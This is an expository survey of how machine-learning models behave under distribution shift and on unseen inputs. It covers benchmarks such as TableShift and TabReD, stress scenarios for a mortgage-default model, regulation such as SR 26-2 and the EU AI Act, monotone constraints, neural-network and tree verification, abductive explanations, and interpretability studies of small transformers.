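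These scores are outdated because the models were small by today's standards. They also can't be used to estimate how much a typical model's performance drops, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets with substantial drops.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 prediction tasks in which the test cases come from a different population than the training cases. The accuracy of well-tuned tree-based models fell by 1.25 to 34.49 percentage points. These drops should be interpreted with caution because the researchers included a task only if accuracy dropped, and for some datasets they tried several splits and kept the one with the largest drop. For sepsis, testing on a different hospital caused no drop, so they split the patients by length of stay instead.

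Four of the tasks withhold a range, much like training below 8 per cent unemployment and testing above it.

| Prediction | Training cases | Test cases | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Outside credit-risk estimate above 63 | Estimate below 63 | 22.58 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 6.05 |
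| High level of lead in a child's blood | Family income above 1.3 times the poverty line | Lower income | 5.12 |
| High blood pressure | Normal weight or underweight | Overweight or obese | 4.36 |

The large drop in accuracy for credit lines may be due more to a change in how many people default than to a failure of the patterns the model learned. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy tended to drop more where the mix of labels had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Suppose a model flags half of the borrowers who will default and 5 per cent of those who will repay. If 10 per cent of borrowers default, its accuracy is 90.5 per cent. If half default, its accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent, although it separates the two groups as well as before.

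Newer results on the same task fit this reading. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that can predict on a new table without further training. They used three of Gardner and colleagues' tasks, including the one on credit lines, and measured AUC, which does not depend on how common each label is. The drops ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models differ from the earlier ones, so the change of measure may not fully explain the difference in results. Loza and colleagues also write that every model got worse on the shifted data, but elsewhere they report a few slightly negative drops, which means that some models improved.

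A model can show a small drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar cases because it does poorly on the familiar ones. The special training methods that Gardner and colleagues tried narrowed the gap mainly by lowering scores on familiar cases. A developer should therefore compare the scores on the unfamiliar cases themselves. Across the 15 tasks, models that did better on familiar cases also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones.

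Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) showed in *TabReD* that a random split can also favour the wrong model. They compared time-based splits with random splits of the same size on eight industrial datasets they had assembled, on subjects such as loan defaults and delivery times. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, led neural networks by less on later data than on random test sets. With random splits, a method that looks up similar past cases beat a simple neural network on the cooking-time and insurance datasets, but it did slightly worse on both in the main time-based test. Developers often cannot run this comparison. Among the 100 older benchmark datasets that Rubachev and colleagues reviewed, at least 53 probably drifted over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-based split.

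Looking up similar cases can fail under drift because an old case may resemble a new one but have an outdated label. *TabDivER* (2026) tested a more varied selection of past cases for foundation models to use. On six of Rubachev and colleagues' datasets, this raised one model's average AUC from 0.904 to 0.909 but lowered another's from 0.919 to 0.916.

The 2026 results suggest that foundation models perform about as well on later data as older methods do. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets, using rolling splits where the task called for them. Foundation models did worse than tuned older methods on datasets with more than 100,000 rows and on tests with entities absent from training, such as a new hospital. Once the analysis allowed for these factors, foundation models had no significant disadvantage on time-based splits. But the comparison only ranks models against each other,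 so the best model on later data may still be much less accurate than it was on earlier data. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, a company that develops foundation models.

Extrapolation is still a clear weakness. *TabularMath* (2026) built 114 tables whose answers come from short computer programs, so the correct answer is known for every input. With 128 training rows, the foundation model TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.999 for answers within the training range, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. When nearly all the answers lay above the training range, its median R² fell to 0.76, the only positive figure among the nine tabular methods tested. The share of answers it got exactly right fell from 39.5 to 7.8 per cent, and sixteen times as many training rows raised that share by only 0.4 percentage points.

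A likely cause is the way these models learn. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that an earlier version, TabPFN-v2, trained on tables split at random into rows with known answers and rows with answers to predict, so the答answers it had to predict usually lay within the range of the known ones. When the researchers used it to forecast trends, its predictions stayed within or close to the range of past values. Random splits give a model little practice at predicting beyond its data, and they do little to test whether it can.

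### Constructed scenarios

A developer can run a model on inputs representing conditions that have never occurred, even though past data contain no labels for them. The 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, from the Federal Reserve and the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), advised banks to run models on extreme inputs and to change several inputs at once, since some problems appear only when inputs change together.

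Engelmann's mortgage equation is easy to test in this way. With house prices growing at 4 per cent, it gives these default rates:

| Unemployment (%) | Forecast default rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 24.9 |
| 28.5 | 55.2 |

The last row uses the highest state unemployment rate of early 2020. A reviewer might well reject a forecast that more than half of mortgages will default, and bar the bank from using the equation above a certain unemployment rate. The forecast of 12.5 per cent is harder to judge, because it might be right without government aid and far too high with it.

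Scenarios can also reveal where models that agree on past data make different forecasts. The lender's both-needed and either-enough models, for example, give very different forecasts when unemployment is high and house prices are rising. At least one of them must be wrong, so the lender knows before deployment that its data can't show which forecast to trust in this case. The lender could conclude less from agreement, because models trained on the same data can omit the same factor. For example, models without a term for government aid could all have made similar wrong forecasts for 2020.

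Testing claims about the model itself does not require labels, so the developer can compare the rule with the model as far outside the training range as needed and record where the rule stops matching the model. Suppose a bank accepts a gap of up to 0.3 points between the two. With training data covering unemployment between 4 and 10 per cent, the rule stays within that gap up to 10.25 per cent unemployment for the tree and about 11.9 per cent for the curve. The bank could print the relevant unemployment limit beside the explanation, so that a reader in a recession would know when to stop relying on it.

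When a model has many input variables, the developer can test only a small share of the possible combinations, and the model may behave differently on the untested ones. Ruling this out for a whole region of inputs requires a mathematical proof.

### Marking where test results apply

A test score is an average over the test cases, so it helps to know whether a new input resembles them. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma proposed a way to mark the "area of applicability" of models that make maps from scattered field samples. They define it as the area where the training data allowed the model to learn the relevant relationships and where its cross-validation score still holds. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

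The method puts all features on the same scale and multiplies each by a weight for its importance to the model. It then calculates a dissimilarity index for each new point:

index = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

To set a threshold, the method calculates the same index for every training point, using the nearest point from a different fold. *waywiser* (2023), a software package that implements the method, defines the threshold as the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times their interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). A new point with an index above this threshold is outside the area.

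Suppose a lender has five training quarters in which unemployment is 4, 5.5, 7, 8.5 and 10 per cent and house-price growth is 5, 2.5, 0, −2.5 and −5 per cent, respectively. The standard deviations are 2.12 and 3.54 percentage points. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation and giving both a weight of 1 puts neighbouring quarters 1 unit apart. The average distance over all ten pairs is 2. If each quarter is its own fold, every training quarter has an index of 1/2, so the interquartile range is zero and the threshold is 0.5.

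| New quarter (unemployment, house-price growth) | Nearest training quarter | Distance | Index | Inside the area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5%, −1% | 7%, 0% | 0.37 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 10%, +5% | 7%, 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | No |
| 14%, −5% | 10%, −5% | 1.89 | 0.94 | No |

In the second row, both values are within their past ranges, but the combination is new. The index detects this and rates the combination as slightly less familiar than 14 per cent unemployment.

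The index depends on the weights. If the model ignores house prices, their weight is zero, and the quarter with 10 per cent unemployment and rising prices has an index of 0. This is a reasonable description of the model, which treats the quarter exactly like one in its training data. But rising house prices may change how many people default, and the index would not reflect that. Weights that come from permutation importance are also distorted when features are correlated.

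The index also considers only the nearest training point. One unusual quarter with 14 per cent unemployment would make similar inputs look familiar, although a model can learn little from a single case. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore propose estimating the density of training data around a new point. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) does this by counting the training points within the threshold distance of that point.

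A more serious objection is that error may not increase with distance from the training data. A linear model can be accurate at any distance if the true relationship is linear. A model can also fail close to its training data if the relationship has changed. The relationship between unemployment and mortgage delinquency had changed by August 2020, and no index based on unemployment could have detected that.

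The evidence is mixed. The documentation for *waywiser* says only that a higher index "often correlates" with larger errors. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between how far a task's inputs had shifted and how much accuracy fell, though they measured whole datasets rather than single points. In the shipping study by Kasahara and colleagues, flexible models responded implausibly to changes in speed, even though very few of the altered inputs were unusually far from the training data.

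The distance between new inputs and the training data seems useful for choosing a test. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) compared several forms of cross-validation for maps. As the new locations became less like the training data, methods that held out whole areas became more accurate and could outperform random splits. Once dissimilarity reached 90 per cent, no method gave an accurate estimate. These results support withholding a range of data about as far from the training data as the inputs the model will receive, but suggest that this approach stops working for very unfamiliar inputs.

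A developer can check whether the index is informative for a model by sorting the cases in a withheld-range test by index and comparing their errors. If errors rise with the index, the threshold is a reasonable warning line, at least for changes like those in the test. If they do not, the index still identifies inputs unlike any the developer has tested, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence that the prediction is wrong.

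### What authorities ask for

SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main US guidance on testing bank models until April 2026, when bank supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgement.

| Subject | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-time tests | Banks should compare forecasts with outcomes from a period not used in development; held-out samples are no substitute | Testing "may include" out-of-time tests |
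| Understanding the model | Banks should explain and document its theory, logic and mathematics | Where theory is hard to evaluate, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical |
| Extreme inputs | Banks should test extreme values to find the limits of the model | Names no such test |
| Monitoring | Banks should review each model at least once a year and watch for inputs that approach its known limits | Frequency and scope depend on the model, its importance and the available data |
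| Judgemental adjustments | Frequent overrides often mean that the model needs revision | A model that no longer performs as expected may warrant overlays, adjustment or redevelopment |

Interpretability measures are now part of validation, but SR 26-2 does not include advice to check whether those measures are faithful or where they stop applying. It also drops the earlier advice on testing extreme inputs. This seems a step backwards, because running a model on such inputs takes little effort and can reveal problems that no test on past data could. The Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also warned that data from good times may not reflect stressed conditions. Many lenders were in this position in February 2020. Banks can still run the older tests under the new guidance.

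SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including these systems.

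The EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties on providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, though probably not a bank's forecast of its total loan losses. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after the system goes on the market, under a documented monitoring plan. Neither article prescribes an out-of-time or withheld-range test.

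These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer that expects to change a medical device's model after approval can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes,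 the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The description of methods includes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and decide whether the new version is good enough.

A manufacturer could use such a plan to commit to an out-of-time test and a minimum score before it retrains the model, which would make it harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The plan could also require the manufacturer to check the explanation again, since retraining may change which features the model uses. But the authorisation covers only the changes in the plan, so the manufacturer may have to submit a new application if a shift requires a different kind of update.

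## Can a proof cover inputs that nobody has seen?

A trained model is a fixed function, so a developer can sometimes prove how it behaves on inputs nobody has seen, just as anyone can prove that x² is never negative without trying every number. For example, the model's splits or weights may be enough to prove that its prediction never falls as unemployment rises, even at rates that appear in no data set. Developers can build such a property into the model during training or check for it afterwards.

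### Building the property in

A monotone constraint stops the prediction from moving in the wrong direction when one feature increases and the others stay the same. The documentation page XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* defines an increasing constraint on a feature x as

f(…, x, …) ≤ f(…, x′, …) whenever x ≤ x′

A lender might require that more debt never lowers a borrower's predicted risk, at any level of debt. In XGBoost, this takes one extra setting.

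Software for tree models rejects any split on the constrained feature that would put the outputs in the wrong order. Splits further down the tree could still break the order, so the software also limits the outputs there. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM, another boosting library, set these limits at the time. If a split gave 0.3 on the low side and 0.6 on the high side, every later output had to be at most 0.45 on the low side and at least 0.45 on the high side. The guarantee extends to the whole model because the model adds up the trees' outputs, and the sum cannot fall as the feature rises if no tree's output does.

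The midpoint limit is stricter than necessary. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, some cases on the low side have a true value of 0.7, and the cases directly opposite them on the high side have an output of 0.8. Predicting 0.7 would preserve the order, but the limit holds the prediction at 0.45. Their more exact method compares only leaves opposite each other and returns 0.7, but it takes longer to run.

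A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and each unit's output never falls as its input rises. These constraints limit networks of ReLU units to convex functions, whose slope never decreases, and networks of sigmoid units to functions that level off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) proved in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if successive layers use units that level off on opposite sides.

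An easier method is to add a penalty during training whenever the prediction moves in the wrong direction. But Sartor and colleagues point out that developers usually apply the penalty only at training cases, so predictions may still move in the wrong direction elsewhere. For example, a penalty applied where unemployment is between 4 and 10 per cent does not guarantee the right direction at 15 per cent. Developers can also train a network without constraints and then use a solver to check whether it is monotone, an approach that *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces to 2020.

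Monotonicity constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared boosted trees with and without these constraints on five public credit data sets. The table shows averages over three software libraries. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the model's predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

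| Data set | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss of AUC (%) | Rise in Brier score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Performance fell most for the bankruptcy model, perhaps because some of its 41 constraints did not match the true relationships. Only the Lending Club test used later data, from 2017 and 2018, when the US economy was calm. These results therefore show how much constraints reduce performance on familiar inputs, but not whether they improve predictions on unfamiliar ones.

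A monotone constraint guarantees only that each model's prediction at 15 per cent unemployment is no lower than its prediction at 10 per cent. The line, tree and curve that fitted the same past data are all monotone, yet their predictions at 15 per cent differ widely.

### Checking a finished tree model

Suppose a model predicts the default rate by adding the outputs of two trees that split on unemployment. The first tree splits at 6 and 9 per cent, which gives it three leaves, and the second splits at 8 per cent, which gives it two. There are six pairs of leaves, but only four intervals to check, because unemployment cannot be both below 6 and above 8 per cent, or both above 9 and below 8.

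| Unemployment (%) | First tree | Second tree | Predicted default rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Over 6, up to 8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Over 8, up to 9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Over 9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

These four rows prove that the prediction never falls as unemployment rises and never exceeds 4.5 per cent. They also prove that the prediction is the same for every unemployment rate above 9 per cent, including 10 and 28.5. An explanation in which each extra point of unemployment adds to the prediction is therefore false above 9 per cent, and the developer can establish this without data from that range. If the second tree returned 0 instead of 1.5 above 8 per cent, the prediction would drop from 2.5 to 2 there, and the check would find the drop.

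With one feature, 500 split points give only 501 intervals, but 20 features with ten split points each give 11²⁰ combinations of intervals, or about 7 × 10²⁰, which is too many to list. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) organises the search as a graph, with a point for every leaf and a link between leaves from different trees whose regions overlap. A set of leaves, one from each tree and all linked to one another, corresponds to one possible output.

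In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this structure to find how far an input can move without changing the predicted class. For a single tree, the calculation takes time proportional to the tree's size. For many trees, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their algorithm instead calculates a distance within which the prediction cannot change. It gave tight bounds for models with hundreds of deep trees and ran hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method.

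### Checking a neural network

A neural network has no short list of intervals to read off, but a developer can calculate limits on its output. Take a small network that predicts the default rate from unemployment, u:

- h₁ = ReLU(u − 4)
- h₂ = ReLU(u − 10)
- prediction = 1 + 0.5h₁ − 0.3h₂

Suppose the developer wants to prove that the prediction does not exceed 7 per cent for any u between 4 and 20, although the training data stop at 10. The simplest kind of bound propagation passes a range through each unit in turn. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 16, and h₂ between 0 and 10. This gives an upper bound on the prediction of 1 + 0.5 × 16 − 0.3 × 0 = 9, which is too high to prove the property.

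The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 16 only when u is 20, while h₂ is 0 only when u is 10 or less. Splitting the range at 10 gives a tighter bound. For u from 4 to 10, h₂ is 0 and the prediction is at most 4. For u from 10 to 20, both units are active and the prediction simplifies to 2 + 0.2u, which is at most 6. The property therefore holds for every u between 4 and 20. Splitting a problem whenever a bound is too loose is called branch and bound.

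The best current tools also start with tighter bounds because they express the limits on each unit as linear functions of the input. Since h₂ is at least u − 10, the prediction is at most 2 + 0.2u, which proves the property without a split.

An exact solver treats each unit's on–off state as a binary variable and searches for an input that breaks the property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver rules out every possibility, the property holds. The two units in this network have at most four on–off patterns, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, so solvers use bounds to discard most patterns without examining them.

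An annual competition gives a good picture of what these methods can handle. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams with 13 tools. The 2026 tasks included these:

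| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold throughout a bounded space with 2 to 6 dimensions |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
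| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

Other tasks required the output to increase with the input, for example in networks that estimate the size of a database query's result. None of the networks was a large language model.

The size of the region matters as well as the size of the network. The VGG-16 task involves a huge network but only small changes to one known image, so the unseen inputs that a proof covers are all close to that image. The control-system task is closer to what a lender facing drift would need, because it covers an entire range of inputs, but its networks are tiny.

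Local properties can also be hard to prove. One 2026 task used six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each image and left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of images correctly, but the tool could prove that the label was both correct and stable for only 66.0 per cent.

Monotonicity makes some of these proofs much easier. If predicted defaults never fall as unemployment rises and never rise as house-price growth increases, the highest prediction over a range of both is at the highest unemployment and lowest house-price growth. The lowest prediction is at the opposite extremes, so two runs of the model give the upper and lower limits. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) applied a related idea to systems that change over time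 and certified the safety of a simulated oscillator network with 13,659 state variables.

Verification software can have bugs. On the main set of tasks, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases and recorded one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool recorded 94 such answers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. A partial remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for tools to output proofs that others can check. A proof applies to only one version of a network, so the developer has to repeat it after retraining.

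### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Solvers can also produce explanations. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features, S, whose current values guarantee that prediction whatever values the other features take. If v is the input and f the model, then for every possible input x:

if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

The set must also be minimal, so that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. To find such a set, the solver starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. If no combination of values for the freed features can change the prediction, the latest feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the set. This takes one check per feature, though *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that finding the set with the fewest features requires a harder search.

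The lender's three models all predict a default rate of 5 per cent for a quarter with 10 per cent unemployment and falling house prices. Shapley values, which are feature attributions, cannot distinguish the model that predicts this rate only when both conditions hold from the one that predicts it when either holds, but abductive explanations can.

| Model | Minimal sets that guarantee a prediction of 5 |
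|---|---|
| Unemployment-only | Unemployment |
| Both-needed | Unemployment and house prices together |
| Either-enough | Unemployment alone, or house prices alone |

The either-enough model's explanation guarantees that the prediction stays at 5 per cent when unemployment is 10 per cent and house prices rise, a combination absent from the past data. A Shapley value averages the model's outputs over many combinations, so it can't guarantee the output for any single one. However, an abductive explanation doesn't measure how much each feature matters. As *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) explains, the guarantee covers only the predicted class. A loan application might stay in the "refuse" class while the model's confidence drops from 95 to 51 per cent.

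The guarantee also holds only while the listed features keep their values. An explanation that lists unemployment at 10 per cent generally covers unseen house prices, but not unemployment at 14.7 per cent. Tree models are an exception, because they treat all values between two neighbouring split points alike. In the two-tree model, a guarantee for 10 per cent covers every rate above 9 per cent.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) measured explanations for 3,755 predictions on 21 data sets with 7 to 60 features, using a laptop. For XGBoost models with 50 shallow trees per class, an abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average and listed 9.0 features. For neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters, explanations listed 19.7 features on average. Computing a counterfactual explanation for these networks, which includes computing an abductive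 one, took 0.3 seconds.

Exact methods are therefore practical for many tree models. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) reports that they ran faster than Anchor, a sampling method that looks for similar rules but cannot guarantee them. Images are much harder, because every pixel is a feature. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), the running time of an abductive method rose steeply as images grew from 100 to 2,500 pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) cut computation time by 36 to 56 per cent on three image data sets by first working with simplified versions of the network, but still set time limits of 100 to 10,000 seconds.

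### Choosing the property and the inputs

A solver can only check a property that someone has written down. Experts can often supply useful properties, such as the direction in which an input should move the prediction, an upper limit or a ban on sudden jumps, and a failed proof may return a counterexample that nobody had considered. Abductive explanations need even less from experts, since the property is that the prediction stays the same. But no one can write a property about a factor that the model leaves out, so if a model has no input for government aid, a solver cannot prove how it responds to aid.

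Specifying which inputs are realistic is harder. A guarantee over the whole input domain also covers combinations that can never occur, such as an unmarried husband. The solver must rule out a change of prediction for these too, so it may keep features in the explanation that make no difference in practice. This is one reason explanations can be too long to be useful.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) shortened explanations by extracting rules from the training data and ignoring inputs that break them. For a small neural network that predicts income, this reduced the average size of the shortest explanations from 7.5 to 3.0 features. For boosted trees on a lending data set, the average fell only from 2.0 to 1.8. The rules fitted the training data perfectly and were true of about 99 per cent of held-out cases.

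Under drift, such rules can bring back the original problem. In the lender's past data, house prices always fell when unemployment was 10 per cent. If the solver accepts this as a rule, unemployment alone becomes a sufficient explanation for the model that requires both conditions. The guarantee then fails when high unemployment comes with rising house prices. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rules may fail on unseen inputs, and their method lists the rules behind each explanation so that people can check them. A developer could keep rules that are true by definition, such as that a husband is married, and drop those that only describe past conditions. Some explanations would then stay long, but a long explanation can be accurate if the model's prediction depends on many features.

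The most serious objection is that a property proved of the model may not hold in the world. In February 2020, a lender could have proved that its model's predicted default rate never falls as unemployment rises. The proof would have remained correct that summer, even though actual default rates fell despite higher unemployment. One reply is that a monotone constraint holds the other inputs fixed. At any given level of government aid, higher unemployment may well still have meant more defaults, so the fault lay in leaving aid out of the model.

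The constraint could also have helped after 2020. A flexible model retrained on data from the pandemic might learn that high unemployment goes with few defaults, and then predict few defaults in a later recession without aid. A monotone constraint would prevent this, but the model would fit the pandemic data less well. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the aid will return, which cannot be proved from the model.

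## Can a network's internals reveal how it will treat unseen inputs?

Solvers can prove how a small network behaves over a wide range of inputs, but they cannot yet do this for large ones. Another approach is to study what happens inside a network as it processes familiar inputs and work out what procedure it follows. Researchers hope that knowing the procedure will let them predict the network's output for inputs nobody has tried, just as someone who knows how a calculator adds doesn't need to test it on every sum.

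In the two-unit network from the discussion of proofs, the second unit, h₂, stays at zero until unemployment passes 10 per cent, and above that it lowers the predicted default rate. Suppose the past data cover unemployment between 4 and 10 per cent. A researcher can observe both units but cannot interpret the weights, as is usual in a network with billions of them. Removing h₂ changes no past prediction, so the researcher leaves it out of the explanation. At 20 per cent unemployment, the explanation then implies a default rate of 9 per cent, but the network predicts 6 per cent.

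### Tools for looking inside

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Most research on internals concerns transformers, which also contain attention heads. A head moves information between positions in a text, and its attention weights show how much it draws from each position. Researchers study these numbers with a few standard tools:

- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.
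- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called latents, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.
- An ablation disables part of a network by replacing its activations with zeros, with their average or with activations from another input.
- A circuit is a small part of a network said to carry out a particular behaviour. To check a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives.

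A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. An ablation tests whether the network uses the information, at least on the inputs included in the test.

### When a simplified network stops matching the original

Researchers often try to understand a component by replacing its activations with something simpler that they can plot or describe. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by putting the simplified version back into the network and running the network on new inputs.

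One study trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a network had to find the most recent bracket still open. The test counted only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. The networks were always right when the pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly always right on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, they were right about 75 per cent of the time.

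The second layer's attention head finds the open bracket by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with one for each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways.

| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the few dimensions in which the lists vary most | Almost the same predictions as the original, even with four dimensions | Much less agreement, and worse predictions than the original |
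| Replace each list with the centre of a cluster of similar lists | Close agreement | Less agreement, and worse predictions than the original |
| Give all attention to the best-matching position | Close agreement | Close agreement on new patterns, but slightly better predictions than the original on deeper nesting |

The main dimensions and the clusters came from 1,000 training strings. A dimension that hardly varies in those strings can still matter for other inputs, just as h₂ matters only above 10 per cent unemployment. With eight dimensions, the simplified network failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions.

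The third simplification uses no data, yet it also diverged from the original. On deep nesting, the original network sometimes attended to the right bracket but also gave too much attention to others. The simplified version removed this fault, which made the network look more reliable than it was. Because simplifications can err in either direction, a developer can't correct for them by assuming that the real network will do a little better or a little worse.

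Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of the networks agreed with the originals more on Java than on three other programming languages. When the researchers simplified one attention head that seems to copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so agreement does not always fall on unfamiliar inputs.

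### Predicting a network's rule from familiar inputs

A more hopeful result comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fitted two different rules:

- Equal count: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nested: accept it only if, in addition, no bracket closes before it has opened.

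Each training string either passed both rules, like `(())`, or failed both, like `((((`. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. The researchers then tried 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which pass the first rule but fail the second.

The networks differed in depth, number of heads, weight decay and random seed. On the new strings, 66 of them followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18 accepted any string that begins with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had intended. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that these networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

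Li and colleagues used a network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. They marked each position where the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, which violates the nested rule. A head "tracks violations" if its attention weights separate these positions from the rest in at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings. One might expect a network with such a head to apply the nested rule.

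Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head followed the nested rule on most new strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that mostly followed the nested rule had such a head, so the method missed the rest. None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nested rule.

Li and colleagues also compared several predictors on held-out networks. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

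| Prediction based on | Familiar training settings | New training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks trained with the same settings were available, the settings alone gave better predictions than the network's internals. Internals were more useful when the training setting was new.

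A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but the training data were also consistent with moving the first auxiliary verb, here "doesn't". Of the models with an attention head that focuses on the main auxiliary, 76 per cent generalised correctly. The published figures imply that about two thirds of all the models did, so checking for this head predicts generalisation modestly better than guessing.

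In both experiments, running the network on an input such as the string )( would have been an easier way to find out which rule it follows. Predictions from internals would be most valuable when nobody knows which inputs to try, but Li and colleagues knew what to look for because they knew the candidate rules in advance. The general attention statistics don't require this knowledge, but someone has to fit them to other networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known.

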